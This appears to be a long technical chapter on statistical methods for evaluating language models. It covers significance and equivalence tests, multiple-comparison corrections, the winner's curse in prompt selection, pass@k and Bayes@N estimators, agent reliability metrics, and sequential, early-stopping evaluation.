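Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. The intervals for A and B stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of their margins, which is 8.1 points, but a gap of 5.8 points is significant in an unpaired test, and 3.1 points is enough in a paired test. Suppose A had scored 71% and B 66%, with only A correct on 45 questions and only B correct on 20. Their intervals would still overlap, from 67% to 70%, but a paired test would give p below 0.01. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, because the standard error of a gap can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

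A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equal either. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a 268-question test of research agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, with a p-value of 0.243. The result is compatible with equal ability, but also with a modest lead for Opus. Almost any two models would show no significant difference on a small enough test.

To support a claim that two models perform equally well, the evaluator has to choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and show that the true gap is smaller. The usual method is *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. One test checks whether A's lead is below the margin, and the other checks whether B's is. Each allows a 5% error rate, and both succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the gap lies within the margin in both directions. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes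 this as shifting the burden of proof, since the evaluator has to demonstrate equivalence. For A and B the 90% interval is 0.4 to 5.6 points, which shows equivalence within 6 points but not within 5.

Showing that two models are equivalent within a narrow margin takes a large test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) considers whether a compressed copy of a model performs within 2 points of another version. In a paired test, the number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the test is. If they have exactly the same accuracy, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence takes about 2,780 questions when they disagree on 13% of questions, and about 640 when they disagree on 3%, as a lightly compressed copy might. If their accuracies truly differ, the test needs more questions, and the number grows without limit as the difference approaches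 2 points.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to test whether models did equally well in both languages. All 12 models that scored well enough to include passed, though four had statistically significant gaps of up to 4.8 points. With a large enough sample, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. Ten points suited the study's aim of checking that the two versions fell in the same broad bands of difficulty. It would be far too wide for ranking leading models, whose developers advertise leads of 2 or 3 points.

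### The best of twenty

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 equally good models, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The highest score will on average be 5.6 points above the true accuracy they all share. With five models the excess is 3.5 points, and with 100 it is 7.5. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the evaluator selects the highest one partly because its error was positive.

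These figures assume independent errors. Models that answer the same questions share some of their error, which raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which model comes first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess for 20 models falls from 5.6 points to 4.0. The excess is also smaller when the models really differ, because the best one then needs less luck to come first.

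Comparing many models also produces false positives. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if all the models are equally good, about nine or ten pairs will show a significant difference at the 5% level. There are three common corrections.

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences.
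- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant. With five comparisons, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/5, and accepts that one and all smaller ones.

For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300, one difference is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni or Holm is suitable when a wrong claim would have serious consequences. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad survey in which a few errors are tolerable, such as the comparison of every pair of models in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026).

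The evaluator also has to decide which comparisons a correction for multiple testing should cover. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about individual characters, compared each pair of models in 18 settings and applied a Bonferroni correction within each pair. This supports claims about a single pair, such as that GPT-OSS-20B beat DeepSeek-R1-32B in nine settings and lost in none, but it doesn't limit the chance of a false positive across all the pairs. An overall average would have hidden the mixed result for another pair, in which Qwen3.6-27B was ahead of Gemma4-31B in five settings, behind in three and not significantly different in ten.

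A single comparison chosen before seeing any results needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Repeatedly checking results during a test and stopping once they look significant also increases the chance of a false alarm, and requires separate statistical methods.

### Choosing the best prompt

None of these corrections removes the excess from the winner's score. The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another.

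Developers often select results before a model reaches a leaderboard, by trying many prompts and reporting the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case called SIREN. After finishing the search, the developer fixes a shortlist of prompts and randomly splits a fresh set of questions in half. Scores on one half determine each prompt's weight, and the final scores come from the other half. SIREN repeats this over ten splits and averages the results. Its bootstrap resamples questions to account for both the noise in the final scores and each question's effect on the weights.

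They tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using 11 open models and two ways of searching for prompts. Choosing the best prompt and scoring it on the same questions gave scores that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value.

Most of that gap may come from something other than the winner's curse. The reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule, which gives a prompt that scores 10 points higher only about 1.1 times the weight. The reference is therefore close to the average for the whole shortlist, which the best prompt should beat even without luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap can reflect different reporting rules.

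Another of their comparisons isolates the effect better. They chose the single best prompt on half the questions, scored it on the other half and averaged the results over ten splits. Scores on the questions used to choose the prompt were only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. This bias is modest, but large enough to reverse a close comparison between a model with a carefully tuned prompt and one with a standard prompt.

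### Gains that shrank on retesting

In early 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning had improved small open reasoning models. Much of the evidence came from AIME'24, the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, on which one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many of these models with the same software and hardware. They ran each model ten times on each of AIME'24 and AIME'25. The table shows mean scores for some of the models built on DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B, each followed by the standard deviation between runs.

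| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, the models' largest gain on AIME'24 was 2.6 points, less than its standard error of 2.9. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most of the models trained from R1-Distill showed no meaningful improvement, with DeepScaleR the clear exception.

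Their main chart makes the gains look less certain than they are, because it compares gains averaged over ten runs with the spread of single runs. The standard deviation of a ten-run average is smaller than that of a single run by a factor of √10. With this correction, DeepScaleR's gain on AIME'24 is 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6. STILL-3, which they describe as showing no significant improvement, gained 6.0 points with a standard error of 2.3, so it probably did improve on those 30 problems. But these standard errors apply only to accuracy on the benchmark itself, and STILL-3 gained just 1.7 points on AIME'25.

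The contrast between the two years was sharper for some larger models. LIMR, trained from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25. Oat-Zero, trained from the same model, gained 7.3 points on AIME'24 and 0.1 on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training suited the older problems too closely. Developers could also have produced this pattern by choosing their settings or final version based on AIME'24 scores. Oat-Zero's training still raised its score on the 500 problems of MATH500 from 64% to 79%.

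### Does a better model mean a better training method?

A paired comparison may show that DeepScaleR is better than the model it started from. Its developers would also like to conclude that their training method works, but that is a claim about models nobody has trained yet. Training involves chance, including the order of the examples and the random numbers used, so the same method can produce a better or worse model next time.

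Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, prove how hard the second claim is to support. In their work the black box is the training method, which the analyst can run on any data but can't inspect. They consider tests that keep the false-alarm rate at α for every possible pair of methods and every distribution of data. If the analyst has N examples and the methods train on n at a time, the power of any such test is at most about

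α × (1 + gap / largest possible gap)^(N/n).

The gap is the average difference in performance between models trained by the two methods. It can't exceed the largest possible gap, so the bracket is at most 2. If α is 5% and the analyst has only about as much data as one training set, power is therefore at most about 10%, however much better one method is. Detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power, when the largest possible gap is 100 points, requires at least 94 times as much data as one training set.

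A very simple test comes close to this limit in some cases. It divides the data into separate training sets, trains new models on each and tests them on one fresh example. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of independent training runs. Adding a thousand questions would improve a comparison of two existing models but would not help predict how the next training run would turn out.

The theorem describes the worst case, because it allows for methods that behave arbitrarily badly on training sets the analyst hasn't tried. Assuming that a method is stable, meaning that removing one training example changes the results little, doesn't help unless the method is so stable that every run gives nearly the same model. Researchers who assume that results follow a regular pattern, such as a bell curve, can learn something from a handful of runs.

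Even changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices in training, can affect a model's score. Wang compared models that differed only in this seed. On NQ, a question-answering test, significant differences between the models were more common than chance would produce, although on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they were less common. A significant lead on a test like NQ could therefore come from the seed alone. To show that one training method is better than another, a developer has to train several models with each method and compare the two groups, counting each training run as one observation.

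## What do scores based on several attempts measure?

Average accuracy is the chance that a single attempt is right, which suits someone who asks once and uses the answer. But a programmer can request ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests, while an airline whose AI agent handles refunds all day needs the agent to get every refund right. Evaluators have other scores for these uses, and each depends on k, the number of attempts.

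| Score | Value on a question with success probability p | Use it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | p | Taking the first answer |
| pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | Trying k times and keeping an answer that passes a check |
| All-k success | pᵏ | Repeating a task k times when any failure is costly |
| Majority vote | Depends on the wrong answers too | Combining k answers when nobody can check them |

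*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Evaluators compute it with an answer key, which users don't have. Users benefit from the extra attempts only if they can recognise a correct answer some other way, such as by running unit tests on a program or checking a formal proof by computer. A user who has to pick one of the k answers at random can expect only average accuracy. On a test with four options per question, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%, even though the guesses don't help a user find the right answer.

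*All-k success*, often written pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts are correct. It falls quickly as k grows. An agent that handles a request correctly 90% of the time has a 35% chance of handling ten such requests correctly.

In a *majority vote*, software collects k answers and returns the most common one. It doesn't need to check whether any answer is correct, but the answers have to be easy to compare, as numbers are. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If its other answers are spread over six wrong values at 10% each, the right answer will almost always win a large enough vote. If it instead gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will almost always win a large enough vote, and voting lowers the score. The evaluator therefore has to keep the answers themselves, because a record of which ones were right or wrong isn't enough to compute a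 majority-vote score.

### Equal averages, different scores

The two models described earlier both have 50% accuracy. One always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance of solving each question.

| Model | Average accuracy | pass@4 | All 4 correct | Majority vote of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
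| Even chance on every question | 50% | 94% | 6% | 50% to 75% |

The last figure is 50% if the second model's wrong answers to a question are all the same and 75% if they are all different, with ties broken at random. A programmer with good tests should therefore prefer the even-chance model, while the airline should prefer the other one.

Real models fall between these extremes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had the same chance of solving every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it rarely or never solves. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so the extra attempts made up for about 93% of its failures, compared with only 29% of Sol's.

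### Estimating pass@k from recorded attempts

An evaluator could estimate pass@4 by making four attempts at each question and noting whether any succeeded. The result would be noisy, because one success in four counts the same as four. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, introduced a better estimator. The evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c successes. The estimate for the question is

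pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n recorded attempts, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the share of choices in which every attempt failed. Any one choice consists of k independent attempts at the question, so the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The share of all-failure choices has the same expected value, so the estimator is unbiased. If there are fewer than k failures, every choice includes a success and the estimate is 1.

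With 16 attempts, 4 successes and k = 4, there are 1,820 ways to choose four attempts, and 495 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 495/1,820, or 0.73. A simpler *plug-in* formula replaces p with the observed success rate, 4/16, and gives 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68. This is equivalent to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice, and the formula overestimates the chance that all four attempts fail.

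The plug-in formula is sometimes right. If the true success probability is 25%, the true pass@4 is 0.68, which is exactly what the formula gives after four successes. But the number of successes varies, and the plug-in estimates average only 0.64 over all possible counts, while the unbiased ones average 0.68. The bias also depends on n, so the plug-in formula can favour whichever model the evaluator ran more often. Chen, Tworek and colleagues concede that their estimator may have slightly higher variance, but recommend it because it allows a fair comparison between different numbers of attempts.

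The same counting works for all-k success, with the estimate C(c, k)/C(n, k). After 12 successes in 16 attempts, the estimate for k = 4 is 495/1,820, or 0.27, whereas the plug-in formula gives 0.75⁴, or 0.32. For all-k success, the plug-in formula is too high on average. Evaluators can also allow some failures by using G-Pass@k, the fraction of possible sets of k attempts in which at least a stated share succeeded. If at least three of the four attempts must succeed, the same 12 successes give 0.76.

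These estimators require independent attempts at the same question. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who apply the formula to the test cases of a single program. If a program passes 15 of its 20 test cases, this misuse gives a "pass@5" of 99.99%, even though the only attempt failed.

An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty of pass@k by treating each question's estimate as its score and computing the ordinary standard error across questions, provided there are many unrelated questions. Clustered questions are harder to handle, since even Qiu's corrected intervals had poor coverage for pass@16.

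### Bayes@N and the case against pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should stop using pass@k to rank reasoning models because it gives unstable rankings when there are few runs. As an alternative, it proposes Bayes@N, which extends the reasoning behind Beta intervals to repeated answers and to more than two grades, such as correct, wrong and invalid.

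For each question, the model has an unknown probability of earning each grade. The prior over these probabilities is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generalises the Beta distribution to several probabilities that add up to 1. As with the Beta interval, a uniform prior is equivalent to one imaginary answer in each grade. Adding the N real answers gives the posterior, which is also a Dirichlet distribution. The evaluator chooses how much each grade is worth, and simple formulas then give the mean and standard deviation of the model's score.

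When answers are only right or wrong, a question with c successes gets the estimate (c + 1)/(N + 2), and the estimate for the whole test is

(1 + N × average accuracy) / (N + 2).

Bayes@N ranks models with the same number of runs exactly as average accuracy does, because a higher average accuracy always gives a higher Bayes@N score. Hariri and colleagues prove this for graded answers too. The score itself can mislead when there are few runs, because Bayes@N pulls it towards one half. After a single run, an average accuracy of 90% becomes a Bayes@N score of 63%, and adding questions doesn't remove this pull.

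An evaluator can also use results from a related model as the prior. In a simulation of updated models, one to four runs of the older version improved the ranking when the new version had only a few runs. Eight or sixteen older runs helped at first but later outweighed the new evidence and made the ranking worse.

In their main experiment, Hariri and colleagues tested 11 models, counting three effort levels of gpt-oss-20b separately. Each model attempted every problem in four 30-problem mathematics contests 80 times. For each contest, they used all 80 runs to produce a reference ranking of the models. They then resampled the runs 100,000 times and recorded how many runs were needed before the ranking matched the reference and stopped changing.

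With average accuracy, results took a mean of 44.2 runs to settle on HMMT'25 and 27.1 on BrUMO'25. With the best version of pass@k, they took about 69.5 runs on HMMT'25 and 48.5 on BrUMO'25. In the slowest resamples, average accuracy needed 78 runs on HMMT'25, 68 on BrUMO'25 and 75 on AIME'24, and it hadn't settled after 80 on AIME'25. With 20 models, every contest had at least one resample that didn't settle.

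As in the study by Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues, a single pair of models with nearly equal accuracy can keep two rankings from matching exactly. Ten runs were enough for a rank correlation above 0.9 on all four contests, which means that fewer than three of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order. In a simulation of two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 runs ranked them correctly 84% of the time, and about 200 runs were needed to reach 95%.

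The comparison with pass@k is of limited use because the reference ranking is itself based on average accuracy. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of the questions and never the rest, while another has a 40% chance on every question. The first has the higher average accuracy, but the second has a pass@4 of 87% against 60%. A correct ranking of these models by pass@4 would never match the reference, even with unlimited runs. On the two AIME contests, rankings by pass@k often failed to match within 80 runs. That could be noise, or the models could really rank differently on pass@k, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A fairer test would compare pass@k from a few runs with pass@k from many. Pass@k might still be noisier than average accuracy, especially when n is close to k, but a programmer who can check eight attempts would have a reason to use it anyway.

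The Bayes@N intervals also treat the questions as fixed, so they describe benchmark accuracy. For 30 questions with 80 answers each and evenly spread success probabilities, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the 30 questions are instead treated as a sample from all similar questions, the standard error is 5.3 points. A ranking that has settled after 80 runs could therefore change when models are tested on the questions from next year's contest.

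Hariri and colleagues give two rules for declaring a winner. One is to wait until the models' intervals no longer overlap, which is stricter than necessary for testing the gap between their scores. The other requires the gap to exceed 1.645 times its standard deviation, which is closer to an ordinary significance test but uses a one-sided threshold.

### What could many attempts reach?

Researchers also use pass@k to explore the range of problems a model can solve at all. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) does this for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times on 290 problems from Tiers 1–3. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model can't solve them by lucky guessing.

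| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Here each doubling of the runs added about one point less than the doubling before it. Some earlier evidence had suggested that the gains stay about the same, in which case enough runs would solve every problem. Epoch AI extrapolated the shrinking gains and estimated that GPT-5's score would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded.

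This rules out that 100 more attempts would solve many more problems, but the model could still have a small chance of success on each problem. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A curve that rises very slowly would also look much like one that has reached a ceiling after 32 runs.

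Pooling these results with other models' runs raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%. To estimate a limit for all the models together, Epoch AI added 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, then 6 for the other models, which gave 70%. It called this guesswork. The additions assume that no two groups of models would solve the same new problems, which makes the limit generous, but Epoch AI took the 6 points for the other models from its ChatGPT Agent estimate.

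Later models scored well above these figures. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, more than GPT-5 had reached in 32 runs. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% for Claude Fable 5 on a revised version. OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the revised Tier 4, which holds the hardest problems. These results show how poorly such a limit predicts the scores of later models, though they don't refute the estimate, which was about the models of October 2025.

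The revision also casts doubt on the limit. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 of the about 300 problems in those tiers and removed five. Some of the problems that no model had "solved" may have had wrong answer keys, and more attempts would not have helped with those.

Repeated runs can still show how much of a new model's score comes from problems that earlier models had already solved. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, models had together solved 13 of the 48 private problems then in FrontierMath's Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, of which 11 were among those 13 and four had not been solved before.

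### Reliability measured separately

All-k success combines ability and consistency, since a model can fail it by being weak or by being erratic. Researchers at Princeton have tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises their study of 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, and concludes that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. The later conference version covers 15 models and corrects a mistake in the preprint's consistency calculation. In it, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve measures in four groups:

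- consistency between repeated runs
- robustness to rephrased requests, tool failures and changed data formats
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, meaning how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results

Agents attempted each task five times on GAIA and on 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, after 24 tasks with known errors were excluded. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on a task, its *outcome consistency* on that task is (2p̂ − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The agent's overall score is its average across tasks.

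Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and even the newest didn't reliably improve on both τ-bench and GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, so there was a wide gap between pass@k and all-k success. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Newer models' confidence matched their average success better than older models' did, but on GAIA it was no better at separating their successes from their failures. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

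Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. The formula equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, so consistency falls as answer variance rises. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect 1, and one with an average success probability of 90% can't have a true consistency below 0.64. This may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, a result Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Using only five runs also inflates the scores of erratic agents, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy.

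Overall reliability rose slowly partly because of how the paper combines its measures. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left little room for gains. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because a good mean can hide a rare catastrophe. They used one agent setup per test and a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, which they say may overstate the reliability of agents tuned for accuracy.

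How much consistency an agent needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

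## Can a valid result be had from fewer questions or by stopping early?

Running a large test in full for every new model is expensive. An evaluator could save money by stopping as soon as the result looks clear, or by asking only the questions that reveal most about the model. Valid methods exist for both, but ordinary statistical tests and confidence intervals aren't valid here because they assume that the evaluator fixed the number of questions in advance and didn't favour some questions over others.

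### Stopping at the first significant result

Suppose two equally good models answer 500 questions, and the evaluator tests the difference between their scores after every 100, stopping if p is below 0.05. A single test at the end would give a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing up to five times raises that rate, because the difference varies by chance as results come in, and each test is another opportunity for it to be large enough to pass the threshold.

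Medical researchers met this problem decades ago because they often look at a trial's results before it ends. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one false alarm and the stricter threshold that brings that chance back to 5%.

| Planned checks | False alarms if each check uses p < 0.05 | Threshold that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
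| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Five independent tests would give a false alarm 23% of the time. The rate here is lower because each check reuses the data from earlier ones, but it still reaches 53% with 1,000 checks. An evaluator who never stops checking will eventually find a significant difference between any two equal models.

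The stricter thresholds work only if the evaluator decides the number of checks beforehand. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock uses as an example, the last of five checks gave a p-value between 0.0158 and 0.05. That would have been significant in a single planned test, but it was inconclusive after five checks because the threshold was then 0.0158.

### Betting against a candidate accuracy

With a *confidence sequence*, the evaluator doesn't have to plan in advance when to check the results. It is a series of intervals, one computed after each answer, and the chance that any of them misses the true value is at most 5%. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs one from a gambling game.

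Pick a candidate value v for the model's accuracy and start with a capital of 1. Before each answer, choose a bet λ, using only the results so far. If the answer scores X, multiply the capital by

1 + λ(X − v).

A positive λ increases the capital when X is above v, and a negative λ increases it when X is below v. The bet λ must lie between −1/(1 − v) and 1/v so that the capital can never go below zero. X can be any score from 0 to 1, including partial credit.

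The table follows three candidate values with λ = 1 throughout.

| Answer | v = 0.3 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1: right | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 2: right | 2.89 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 3: wrong | 2.02 | 1.13 | 0.29 |
| 4: right | 3.44 | 1.69 | 0.35 |
| 5: right | 5.85 | 2.53 | 0.41 |

The evaluator rejects a candidate once its capital reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. If the model keeps answering correctly, the evaluator rejects 0.3 at the eighth answer and 0.5 at the eleventh.

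If v is the true accuracy, X − v averages zero, so each bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1 however the gambler bets. The chance of the capital ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would have an expected capital above 1, which is impossible in a fair game.

The evaluator plays a separate game for each candidate accuracy and keeps the values not yet rejected. The true accuracy is rejected only if its own game reaches 20, regardless of the other games, and the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The remaining interval is therefore valid whenever the evaluator stops, even if they stop because they like the result.

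The bets in the table can reject only values that are too low. For a two-sided interval, the evaluator bets half the starting capital in each direction, so either half has to grow 40-fold to reject a value on its own.

The freedom to stop early makes the intervals wider. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping bets at a half or three quarters of the maximum, because a gambler who bets the maximum can lose everything on one answer. With the cap at a half, 30 right answers out of 30 give a lower limit of 79%. An evaluator who had planned on exactly 30 questions could use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which has a lower limit of 88.4%.

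The same game can compare two models. Let X be 1 when model A wins a question on which the two disagree and 0 when B wins. Then v = 0.5 means the models are equally good. In the earlier example, A won 40 of these questions and B won 25. Even the best constant bet, chosen in hindsight, turns a capital of 1 into only 5.7, so the evaluator would have to keep testing.

### Predicting the answers that nobody asked for

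Evaluators often have question-by-question records of earlier models on the same test. The method of Wu and colleagues uses them to predict the new model's chance on every question, and then asks mainly the questions whose outcomes are hard to predict. It corrects the predictions as it goes. On a test of N questions, each answer gives an estimate of the score on the whole test:

average prediction + (score − prediction) / (N × chance of asking that question).

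Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the average prediction is 70%. The evaluator asks a question with a predicted chance of 60%, which had a 2 in 1,000 chance of selection, and the model gets it right. The result exceeds the prediction by 0.4, so the correction is 0.4/2, or 20 points, and the estimate is 90%. A wrong answer would have given 40%. Single estimates are very noisy, but they average out to the right value because a question that is twice as likely to be selected has its correction halved. Bad predictions make the corrections larger and the interval wider, but they don't bias the estimate.

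With complete records of 2,200 earlier models on the target test, Wu and colleagues matched the precision of uniform random sampling using a fifth to a quarter of the questions. When they used records from a different test instead, the gain was at most 1.32-fold. Their interval is a large-sample approximation that assumes the number of questions is fixed in advance, so an evaluator can't stop at will and still rely on it.

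*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines these predictions with the betting game. Its rule favours questions that should make the capital grow fastest at whichever end of the current interval is harder to reject. Hsu and Shekhar also try mixing in questions that improve the predictions and questions drawn uniformly. In theory, the intervals are valid at every stopping time, even if the predictions are poor. But the version they ran checks only a grid of candidate values, and they call it heuristic.

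The savings in simulation were smaller than the theory suggests. Hsu and Shekhar simulated five kinds of new model on 500 questions and measured how many questions each selection rule needed to reach an interval of a given width. No rule was best throughout, and uniform sampling often did about as well as the more elaborate rules. One reason is that a question with a tiny chance of selection gets a very large correction when it is selected. To avoid ruin, the gambler has to keep every bet small, so the capital grows slowly.

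Progress was also slower when the new model differed from the old ones. In one difficult case, the new model had an accuracy of 94%, while the earlier models in the records averaged 26%. An evaluator who tests a current reasoning model against records from older chat models is in a similar position.

### What CELEUS saves

*CELEUS* (2026) uses the same kind of correction, but its predictions come from a small language model instead of old records. It gives priority to questions whose predictions are likely to be wrong. Its interval is valid at every stopping time. If the pool of questions is a random sample from a wider population, the interval covers accuracy on that population.

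The experiments ran each method until the 95% interval was 5 points wide. The table gives the median number of graded answers.

| Test | Betting with uniform sampling | *CELEUS* without predictions or selection | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The method in the last column needs 54% to 62% fewer questions than the method in the first. Part of that saving comes from never repeating a question and keeping count of the ones already graded. The method in the middle column does both, and it also draws questions uniformly, like the first. Predictions and selection together account for the remaining saving, which is 18% to 37% relative to the middle column.

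The baseline also uses many questions. An evaluator who fixes the sample size in advance needs at most about 1,540 random questions for an ordinary 95% interval of the same width. Fixing the size is the better choice for anyone who wants a set width and can plan ahead. Stopping early helps when the evaluator has a yes-or-no question and the answer isn't close, such as whether a model that is nearly always right scores above 50%.

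*CELEUS* saves grading but not model calls, because the model has to answer the entire pool of questions before the procedure starts. It therefore suits answers that experts must mark by hand, but not a mathematics test with an answer key, where generating the reasoning is the main expense. The interval also includes an allowance for the wider population, which depends on the size of the pool. With 500 questions, this allowance alone makes the interval 13 points wide, and an interval 5 points wide requires at least about 3,500.

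*CELEUS* remained valid in a simulation, where its interval missed the true value 2% of the time when it stopped. A rival method, Cer-Eval, uses the same answers to group the questions and to compute its interval. It missed the true value 16% of the time, though its stated error rate was 5%.

### A Bayesian rule for stopping

UK AISI's stopping tool, optstop, plugs into Inspect. As Pilditch (2026) describes in *Knowing When to Stop*, it fits a Bayesian statistical model like those in HiBayES while the test is running. It stops repeating a question, or testing a whole group of questions, once the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width.

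Pilditch tried the tool on nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions and ten answers per question. With a target width of 5 points, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the answers. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. For right-or-wrong grading, the tool would have skipped 59% to 84% of the answers. Part of the reduction comes from skipping repeated answers to the same question that would have added little.

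A posterior depends only on the prior, the equation and the data, not on why the evaluator stopped. This is the Bayesian argument for stopping freely, but it doesn't guarantee that 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. The rule ensures that the interval is narrow, but a narrow interval can still miss the true accuracy. In Pilditch's own simulation, intervals with a stated level of 94% contained the true accuracy about 80% of the time.

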